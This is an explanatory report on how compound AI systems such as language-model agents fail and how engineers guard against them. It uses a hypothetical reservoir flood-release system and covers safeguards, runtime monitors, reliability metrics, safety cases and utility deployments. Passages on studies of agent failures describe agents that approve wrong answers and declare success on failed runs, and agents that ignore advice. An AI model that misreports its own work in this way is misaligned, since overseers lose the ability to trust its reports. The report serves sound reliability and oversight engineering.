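In one case, a rebuild of the index changed how the software scaled the document vectors. After that, 40% of the documents that reached the language model were irrelevant, and it wrote fluent, confident answers from them. The answers' F1 score, which measures their match with correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

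The paper does not explain why scaling mattered. By the formula it should not, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. A likely reason is that many search programs take a shortcut, scaling every vector to length 1 in advance and then computing only q · d. Suppose the question is (1, 0), a relevant document is (0.8, 0.6) and an irrelevant one is (0.6, 0.8). The relevant document scores 0.8 and the irrelevant one 0.6. If the rebuild stores the irrelevant document at twice its proper length, as (1.2, 1.6), it scores 1.2 and ranks first.

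The health checks could not have raised an alarm, because they covered only speed, error rates and whether each component was running. The search returned the usual number of documents on time, and the language model returned text without an error code.

A similar incident in the same collection lasted nine days. A scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model, while questions were still embedded with the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the investigation began only when a user complained. The search software calculated that similarity for every question, so a graph of it would have shown the fault on the first day.

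A storm usually lasts less than 4.2 days, so if the reservoir's language model retrieved the operating rules from a faulty index, the authority might not discover the fault until it reviewed the flood afterwards.

The true share of silent failures may be higher than 51%, because the collection could not include failures that nobody noticed. The coding may also undercount silent failures. Paul and Nandy put 22% of incidents in a separate group of outputs with the right format but the wrong meaning, which they describe as invisible to health checks. By that description, nearly all of these should count as silent too, but only 11% of incidents belong to more than one of the paper's three cross-cutting groups (the third is cascades, at 34%).

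Companies that build the models also struggle to diagnose drops in quality. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first found these reports hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and found three separate infrastructure bugs. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about its coding tool, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated product changes that affected different users at different times, so the complaints formed no clear pattern.

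### How agents fail as a team

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known classification of failures among language-model agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It is based on records of agents working in seven popular frameworks, a collection that grew to more than 1,600 runs. MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification.

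One team of coding agents had to write a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", but produced one that accepts pairs of coordinates. MAST classifies this disregard for the task's specification as a system design failure, because the causes can include how developers set up the roles and instructions.

Misalignment between agents includes cases where one agent has information that another needs, but the information is not shared. In one run, a supervising agent tried to log in to an account through an agent that operated a phone. The phone agent did not tell the supervisor what format the username required, and the supervisor did not ask. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gave up.

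The verification category includes checks that are missing, too shallow or wrong. The agent reviewing another chess program checked that the code compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess, so the program passed with faults that appeared as soon as someone played.

MAST overlaps only partly with Paul and Nandy's list. It describes how agents handle their instructions and interact with one another, while most of the faults in the 150 incidents lie in indexes, tools and data formats. The reservoir system has one language model and five specialised components, so the incident list is the better guide to its likely faults. Shallow verification could still affect it, for example if the language model checked that a recommendation cited a rule but not that the rule applied.

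Cemri and colleagues studied models from the time of GPT-4o, which are now obsolete. Newer models still produce failures of all three kinds, but in different proportions.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which a single agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the three models, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, a design failure that never occurred with Gemini. Some failure modes were harmless. Kimi-K2, the third model, repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, which is often a sensible way to check whether a repair has held.

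Wrong verification was the best predictor of failure for all three models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that it occurred in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of this gap is to be expected, since an agent that declares success in a failed run has, almost by definition, verified its work wrongly. But the finding also shows that agents often stopped after approving a wrong answer, which a check outside the model might have prevented. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the software require hard evidence, such as a cleared alarm, before it lets an agent finish.

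Advice from a stronger model can replace one kind of failure with another, because it adds a hand-off between models. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, had Gemini 3 Flash do the work with advice available from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software repairs, Flash alone solved 18% of the tasks, and verification was the main problem in 86% of its failures. With a small program that had learned when to ask for advice, success rose to 48%, and verification was the main problem in only 34% of the remaining failures. But in 58% of them, the main problem was that Flash ignored the advice. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that relevant advice had arrived and Flash had not acted on it. Across all the experiments, ignored input accounted for 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% in MAST's own data.

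Verification rarely failed in a different setting, the simulated escape rooms of *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), where teams of agents had to solve puzzles. Teams with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48% of the rooms and teams with GPT-5.4 solved 24%. Across five models, agents correctly verified whether a puzzle was solved 98.8% of the time, but they only had to check whether two objects had disappeared. Most failures came from faulty reasoning or from an earlier failure in the same puzzle. MAST has no category for either, so the researchers added both. Their method probably overstates how many failures came from earlier ones, because it attributes every later failure in a puzzle to the first failure.

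Ma and colleagues also class between 7.7% and 30.4% of failures as silent, depending on the model. They call a failure silent when a step fails but the team still solves the puzzle, so these figures are not comparable with Paul and Nandy's 51%.

### Five safeguards, tested with deliberate faults

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, so engineers test safeguards by introducing faults on purpose and observing what follows. This technique is called fault injection.

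Paul and Nandy built a question-answering system with six components: a router for incoming questions, a document search, a program that reorders the search results, a language model, a program that runs outside tools, and an orchestrator. They devised one fault for each of the 23 failure modes, such as swapping the embedding model or slowing a tool down in steps of 200 milliseconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with a safeguard and 100 times without it.

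| Safeguard | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A failure reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 (down 89%) | Under 2 milliseconds; 30 seconds of substitute answers once it trips |
| Quality gate | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 milliseconds per request (median) |
| Component isolation | A failure affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% (down 64%) | 18% more memory at peak |
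| Semantic validator | Caught 81% of errors in meaning that format checks had passed | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
| Typed interface | Integration failures down 92% | 5 to 15 milliseconds per hand-off |

A circuit breaker counts a component's failures and cuts it off after too many, in this case five within 30 seconds. The components that depend on it then immediately get a prepared substitute answer. At the reservoir, the substitute for a missing forecast should be a message that there is no forecast, because a zero, or an old forecast without its date, would look like a real one.

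A threshold of five failures in 30 seconds is reasonable for a busy website, but a river forecaster that runs every ten minutes could fail all night without reaching it. A breaker that counts only error codes will also miss most AI faults, because the component returns a success code with poor content. Paul and Nandy therefore have the breaker monitor measures of quality as well.

Quality gates between components check whether an output is good enough to pass on. One gate in the test required an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved documents. The average during the nine-day incident was 0.41, so this gate would have detected the problem immediately. Another gate checked whether the documents supported the language model's answer. Neither gate would catch an operating rule that is relevant but out of date.

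The paper reports how many faults the gates caught but not how many good outputs they blocked. That omission matters because even a small rate of false alarms can cancel much of a check's benefit in a chain of six steps. For services that need fast answers, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gate in parallel and logging problems for engineers to review later, though the user still receives the bad answer. They reserve blocking gates for high-stakes outputs. A dam can use these because its engineers plan hours ahead, so a 120-millisecond delay doesn't affect their work.

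Component isolation gives each component its own memory, connections and quota of requests. On the night of the storm, dozens of calls from crews could overload the speech recogniser. With isolation, the transcripts arrive late but the river forecaster keeps running. Isolation does not stop wrong content from passing between working components.

A typed interface fixes what each field may contain, and software checks every message against it. For the inflow forecast, the authority could require a number, its unit, the hours it covers and an explicit mark for missing data. That mark would have prevented the dead rainfall station's missing data from becoming a reading of zero. A type that requires only a number would have accepted the values in the wrong units that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

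Semantic validators check whether a value of the right type also makes sense. A water level above the top of the dam, for example, has the right type but is probably wrong. Wrong values are harder to catch when they are plausible, like the forecast of 150 cubic metres per second when the true inflow was 300. A fixed range check would accept that forecast, but a validator that compared it with the rise in the water level would reject it.

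*Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks of this kind for hand-offs between agents and matches them to MAST's failure modes. Checking for required fields addresses withheld information, and comparing names and values across hand-offs addresses ignored input. The match is conceptual, and the paper does not claim it proves that the checks solve those failures. The method Xie and colleagues used to block false claims between agents is similar.

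A larger model may not remove the need for safeguards against faulty tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an experiment that interfered with the tools agents called, across 1,350 test conditions. The average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. The three software frameworks tested differed in how well they coped with the faults, which suggests that their error handling mattered more than the model's size. The experiment compared only two models, both from the same family.

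Similarly, Sebin and colleagues cite earlier work on MAST in which better prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while changes to the system's structure, such as software that decides when a run must stop, improved it by up to 53%.

### How much weight the results can bear

The percentages in the table come from one system tested under controlled conditions with two small, old language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Paul and Nandy listed the faults themselves, designed safeguards for them and then tested the safeguards on one example of each fault. A fault they had not listed would be a harder test. They describe their results as indicative and expect systems with 20 or more components, or with people in the loop, to fail in further ways.

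The sample of incidents has a similar bias. The 53 company reports came from a few organisations, and the open-source ones over-represent two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Paul and Nandy warn that systems in health care may show a different pattern of failures.

In the paper's main result, systems with at least three safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with only basic monitoring, a reduction of 71%. The comparison favours the safeguards because the baseline, as the paper acknowledges, lacked even software that retries a failed call after increasingly long pauses, which most engineering teams already have. The comparison is also of little use for judging silent failures, because if people need 4.2 days to notice a problem, the minutes they spend repairing it account for only a small part of the damage.

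According to the paper, no single safeguard addresses more than 40% of the failure modes, but Paul and Nandy's slides instead give 40% as the most that any one safeguard shortens recovery.

A cautious engineer could still use much of this work. Typed interfaces take little effort to add, and their benefit comes from how they work, so it should carry over to a reservoir even if the 92% figure does not. The figures for quality gates and semantic validators transfer less well because these safeguards depend on thresholds that someone has to set for each system. None of the five determines what counts as a safe release of water.

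### A simple controller with the last word

Control engineers have an older method, the Simplex architecture, for using a component they cannot fully trust. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) sets out its three parts: a high-performance controller that offers no guarantee, a safe controller that is simple and less capable, and a monitor that selects which of them is in charge at each moment.

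For example, a program can sort a list with a fast method that nobody has proved correct, check that the result contains the same items in the right order, and switch to a slow, proven method if the check fails. The final list is always correct, even when the fast method makes mistakes.

The approach suits AI because engineers only have to verify the monitor and the safe controller, which can be a few pages of ordinary code. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment always leave a gap, because the system will meet conditions that nobody anticipated, and recommends this kind of protection while the system runs.

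Engineers have used the method in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). The paper extends it to a team of AI agents by placing a rules engine between the agents and validated algorithms. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies the same separation to industrial advice, treating a language model's recommendation as an untrusted proposal that must pass a series of independent checks. ADMITBench is a benchmark, and its developers do not offer it as protection for a working plant. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to agents that fail because they reason badly or ignore a protocol.

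Water releases are a favourable case because the main limits are physical. Suppose four hours of the storm remain, the authority plans for an inflow of at most 350 cubic metres per second, and the river through the town can carry a release of at most 250. At worst, the reservoir has to hold back 100 cubic metres per second. With a surface area of 2 square kilometres, its level would rise by 18 centimetres an hour.

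The free height F below the maximum safe level is now 90 centimetres. Before accepting a release R for the next hour, the monitor checks that enough free height will remain for the three hours after it:

F − (I − R) × t / A ≥ (I − R_max) × (T − t) / A,

where t is one hour and T is four hours. The right-hand side comes to 54 centimetres. Solving for R gives a minimum release of 150 cubic metres per second, so the permitted range runs from 150 to 250.

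Now the forecaster makes the same mistake and predicts an inflow of 150, and the language model proposes a release of 100. In the worst case, that release would leave only 45 centimetres of free height. The monitor rejects the proposal, and the safe controller replaces it with a release of 150. Neither uses the forecast, so the failed rainfall station cannot affect them. The engineer sees the corrected figure and is still the one who gives the order.

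*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that this protection gives the advanced controller only as much freedom as the safe controller's certified region allows. The paper enlarges that freedom for a mobile robot by calculating the region for the robot's current situation. At the reservoir, the freedom depends on the assumed worst storm. If the authority raised its planning figure from 350 to 375, the only permitted release would be 250 cubic metres per second. Above 375, there would be no permitted release, and the authority would have needed to lower the reservoir earlier.

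### What fixed limits let through

The limits allow any release between 150 and 250 cubic metres per second, even a poor choice. If the forecast were too high and the language model proposed 250 when 150 was enough, the authority would lose 360,000 cubic metres of summer water every hour.

The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If the camera read the water level 30 centimetres too low, the calculated free height would be 120 centimetres, and the formula would allow the system to release no water. An hour later, in the worst case, 27 centimetres would remain instead of the required 54. The monitor therefore needs its own level gauge. It should not share software with the rest of the system either. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that every identical copy contains.

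A verified program can still enforce the wrong limits. The proof assumes that storm inflow stays at or below 350 cubic metres per second, that the river can carry 250, and that the gates move when the engineer orders it. A larger storm, a fallen tree in the channel or a jammed gate would void the guarantee, but the program would keep approving releases as before.

The map and the spoken warning are harder to protect. No formula shows that a sentence is safe to broadcast. Software can block a recording if its plan version differs from the map's or if it names a road listed as flooded, but it can't detect wording that residents will misunderstand.

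Other public services often lack a safe fallback. A benefits office could cap the payments that a system approves, but it has no limit that protects everyone, as a maximum water level does. Holding back every doubtful payment would protect the budget but leave families who qualify without money.

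## How can the reliability of the whole system be measured?

A monitor can rule out the most dangerous water releases, but the authority also needs to know how often the system's advice is good. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) defines reliability as the probability that a service does what it is required to do, without failure, under stated conditions of use. A system can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

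Tests that look for faults do not measure this probability. When Paul and Nandy injected one example of each of 23 faults, they learned how their system reacted to each fault, but not how often those faults would occur in use. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Repairing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. To estimate reliability, testers need test cases in the same proportions as in use, or a way to correct for the difference.

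### One success or eight in a row

Most tests report average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), much research on agents reports nothing else, too often from a single run. Repeated runs allow two more measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

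pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A system that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but it succeeds on all eight only 43% of the time.

Pass@k is useful when someone can tell which attempt was right, for example by running tests on computer code. An engineer who receives a new recommendation every hour during a storm needs all of them to be right, so pass^k is the better measure in that case.

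The ranking of systems can depend on whether we count tasks completed at least once or tasks completed every time. *Bank-World* (2026) reports results for two models that attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. The Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while the Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and six every time.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but their pass^8 scores are 43% and 90%. The authority could use the second system safely once it knew which task to keep for its own staff.

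Wang and colleagues point out that the formulas work only if one attempt doesn't affect the next. Before each replay of a storm, the authority's testers would have to clear the language model's memory and restore the original data.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 metrics, grouped into four dimensions, that draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. The last column of the table adds an invented test for the reservoir.

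| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Replay one storm hour five times and compare the recommended releases |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Rename a field in the gauge readings |
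| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (which combines the two) | Compare the system's confidence with its record |
| Safety | How often the system breaks a rule, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm | Count releases above what the river can carry |

The metrics deliberately measure something other than accuracy. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of

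(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It is 0.64 for a task with a 90% success rate and zero for one with 50%. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds, but also for one that always fails, so it means little without the accuracy figure.

Calibration is also easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates good advice from bad. A system that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for good and bad advice, so it doesn't help the engineer decide which recommendation to doubt.

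The researchers average the first three dimensions into one score. They report safety separately because, if it were included, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average.

The researchers tested 15 configurations of 14 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. OpenAI's models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings) and GPT-5.5. Google's were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Agents using these models worked on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench.

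Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but discrimination improved only on customer service.

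Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when a request was merely reworded. In the previous section's experiment, by contrast, faulty tools cut agents' scores by more than half. A robustness score therefore depends heavily on which faults the testers choose.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one software set-up per benchmark, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They also measured agents on office-style work, not systems that help run a utility. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory need two further dimensions, recoverability and governability.

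### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in newer models by giving 18 of them 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and the questions in each family set the same task with different details. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

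The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 86% on the stricter score, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. If their errors had been spread evenly across all the questions, their average on the stricter score would have been about 60%, so a small number of questions accounted for many of the errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. Asking the same model again does not fix such errors, and asking another model may not help either. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

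Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

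These error rates do not apply to everyday pictures, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail. For one question in each family, the researchers also collected answers from four people working without tools, and 91% of the answers were right. In the larger pool these questions came from, people did best on vision, where the models did worst.

The test covers single models, but the result matters for any compound system that begins with images. The reservoir's vision model must read the water level and judge the position of the gates. If it is right 97% of the time, 3% of recommendations start from a wrong reading, however good the other components are. The language model can't correct the reading by reasoning for longer, because it never receives the video. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent misreads "10.5K units"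 in a bar chart as "105K", and other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand.

The authority should therefore test the vision model separately against a level gauge, and repeat the test with small changes to the scene. It should pay particular attention to debris in front of a gate, since hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined.

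### Why rare failures take so many tests

A few hundred trials can show whether a system is right about 97% of the time. A mistake that could flood a town has to be much rarer, and a clean test record is weaker evidence of that than it seems. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

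p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, gives the exact values for 20 and 50 trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
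|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 520 (the size of AdvBench, a common safety test) | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that dangerous recommendations are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system makes one recommendation an hour and the reservoir has 200 storm hours a year, those trials would take 150 years. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000. Even a system twice as good as required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

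The trials also have to be independent, and hours from the same storm are not. The formula that converts correlated judges into independent votes can roughly estimate how much this reduces the effective number of trials. If the 30,000 hours come from 1,250 storms of 24 hours each, and failures within a storm have a correlation of 0.2, the hours are equivalent to about 5,400 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 1 in 1,800.

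Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. Testing a system on thirty thousand quiet afternoons reveals almost nothing about how it performs in a storm when a rainfall station has stopped reporting. Zhao explains that testers can overrepresent such cases if they later weight the results by how often each case occurs. Suppose a station fails in 2% of storm hours. If the system handles 3,000 such hours without a mistake, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 0.1%, so they probably add less than 0.002 percentage points to the failure rate across all storm hours. This works only for conditions that the testers have thought of and whose frequency they know.

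An independent safeguard can further reduce the testing needed. If the language model proposes a dangerous release in at most 1 hour out of 100, and the monitor misses at most 1 dangerous proposal in 100, together they let through a dangerous release in at most 1 hour out of 10,000. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to support each 1-in-100 rate with 95% confidence, although confidence in the combined figure falls to about 90%. The monitor's trials must use the kind of dangerous proposals that the language model actually makes, in the conditions in which it makes them.

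### When a component changes

A system's record without failures applies only to the version that produced it, as the reservoir's switch to an unbiased forecaster showed. Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as a different agent, and retesting any agent after a software update.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers can update a language model without notice, so the owner may not even know it has changed. If the authority's supplier updated its model twice a year, each version would run for about 100 storm hours, enough to show only that its failure rate is probably below 3%.

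Earlier evidence still has some value after the system changes. A new speech generator does not affect the river forecaster's accuracy, and the authority can replay past storms through the updated system. But the authority first has to know what changed. Wang and colleagues recommend recording, with every test, the model's version, prompts, tools, memory, checks, recovery rules and the point at which a person takes over.

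### From simulation to a limited pilot

Since no single test is enough, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do. Their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute is about language-model agents, but the stages also suit the reservoir.

The first stage is simulation, in which the real agents work in a virtual environment. The authority could simulate storms, disconnect rainfall stations and change the wording of messages. The report's hypothetical power cut shows why wording matters. One agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it has stopped getting worse. Another agent takes this to mean it has been repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

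Simulations miss problems that the simplified environment leaves out. The report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of four, a simulated rate of 0.5% becomes an estimate of 2%. The factor is a matter of judgement, and it can't turn a rate of zero into a useful estimate. For rare failures, the report therefore favours deliberately stressing the system rather than running it many times under normal conditions.

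The second stage is a sandbox, where the system faces realistic conditions but has no effect on the outside world. The authority could feed it live data during a storm without showing its recommendations to the engineers, so a bad recommendation could do no harm. Afterwards, the authority could compare the recommendations with what the engineers did.

The next stage is a limited pilot, in which the system might advise on one small reservoir while a second engineer checks every recommendation. These extra checks can hide problems that will appear once they end, so a successful pilot does not show that one tired engineer would catch the same mistakes. The last stage is full use with continued monitoring.

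If one stage's results contradict those of the previous stage, the authority should find out why before continuing. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it leaves the pilot, with higher minimums for agents that act without human approval. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it is not reliable enough to work unsupervised.

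### What a safety case adds

Test results, even those required by law, do not establish whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired.

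Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. At the reservoir, the top claim might be that the water will stay below its maximum safe level whatever the language model recommends, and narrower claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor rejects every release outside the safe range | Proof of the program; tests with dangerous proposals | A wrong level reading |
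| The monitor's gauge is accurate | Comparison with manual readings during storms | Debris or a power cut |
| Inflow stays below 350 cubic metres per second | Flood records | A larger storm |
| The gates move when the engineer orders it | Maintenance tests | A jammed gate |

The argument is the calculation from the previous section, which shows that the level stays safe if all four claims hold and the engineer orders a release the monitor allows. That last condition needs its own evidence because the engineer can overrule the monitor. Writing the argument down exposes gaps like this and also shows that nothing in the table supports the flood map or the spoken warning. A reviewer could therefore approve the advice on releases without approving the warnings.

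Lee and colleagues argue that a safety case for AI needs continual updating, because both the models and their uses change. They tried their approach on a system that evaluates tenders for a government, not one that runs a public utility. The structure would help the authority decide what to retest. If the supplier replaced the language model, the authority would need to retest any claim about the quality of the recommendations, but the evidence on the gauge, the inflow and the gates would still be valid.

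## Where do such systems already inform decisions about power, water and care?

The reservoir system is hypothetical, and much of the AI that utilities describe using is simpler. A typical tool is a single model that forecasts demand or ranks equipment for repair. Such a model becomes part of a compound system only when software passes its output to another component, such as a language model that recommends what to do.

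### In use at power companies

Power companies use AI to help forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit have held back wider use. One expert quoted in the article said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it, and why. That is one person's judgement, not a survey, but the problem would be worse in a compound system, where a bad recommendation can start in any component or at any hand-off.

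To reconstruct how the system reached its recommendation for the reservoir, an engineer would need the exact message at every hand-off, the time it was sent, the version of the component that sent it, and the operating rules as the language model received them. The engineer could then follow the figures from step to step and find the first one that was wrong. The final recommendation alone would not show whether the forecast was wrong or the language model had misread a correct one.

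The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two narrow machine-learning tools in use. One forecasts the charge in storage batteries and the power that large flexible customers will draw, and the other detects unusual prices in the electricity market. The document presents AI recommendations to control-room staff mainly as an opportunity. It describes language models as promising supporting tools under expert oversight, but warns that they have had little training data on power systems, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. ERCOT may have added tools since, as it planned to open a data and AI division in January 2026.

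On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The order starts an inquiry and does not assess how well the tools work, although the headline called it an audit.

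New York utilities reportedly use AI to predict power cuts and electricity use. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage trees and other vegetation, and Consolidated Edison uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping. National Grid uses the GridCARE system to free up connection capacity for large new customers. This use comes closest to an allocation decision, because connection capacity is scarce.

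The inventories would be more informative about compound systems if they also showed which tools use other tools' output. A utility might list an image model that detects overgrown trees and a program that schedules repairs as two separate uses. If the program relies on the model's output, it will not schedule work on trees the model misses.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced a set of tools with Google in September 2026. The utility will predict demand using WeatherNext 2, a weather model that gives probabilistic forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Google is also helping to build a custom forecasting model that accounts for two artificial lakes large enough to affect the local weather. Separately, the utility uses Google's AI agent platform to speed up financial forecasting. If it connects the demand forecasts to those agents, it will have a compound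 system in which an error in the weather forecast could affect the budget.

Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, said that agents would carry out some multi-step processes autonomously, while people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management. The utility declined to say which processes. Wilson said that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that on a very hot or cold day the emergency power could cost up to $100,000 an hour, or about $1,000 per megawatt-hour. She expects better forecasts to save millions of dollars a year, but the utility has not yet measured any savings.

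### Trials and research in electricity

Software from the company Emerald AI changes how much power data centres draw. When a utility requests a reduction, the software turns the request into a target that the data centre can meet, coordinates the centre's computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators, and reports the result to the utility. Emerald AI calls the software an orchestration layer, but this label does not necessarily mean that it uses several AI models.

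Much of the human approval happens before the event. The utility sets the minimum notice and the maximum size, length and frequency of reductions. The data centre sets floors that protect its critical work. Emerald AI says that utilities keep full authority over when to call for a reduction.

In a British test, the software cut the load of AI computing by more than a third in under a minute. In Oregon, it cut a data centre's power use by 20% after signals from Portland General Electric during simulated weather emergencies. Silicon Valley Power, which plans its own trial, insists on full control of the breaker that disconnects the data centre. The breaker resembles the simple backup controller in the Simplex architecture, but Anuja Ratnayake of the Electric Power Research Institute warns that the sudden loss of a very large data centre would cause other problems on the grid.

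Most of the US government's work in this area is at an earlier stage. The Energy Department launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) covers nearly 300 projects that will develop and demonstrate AI methods. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that some of the funding will go to tools for running the grid, studying new connections and supporting operators in real time.

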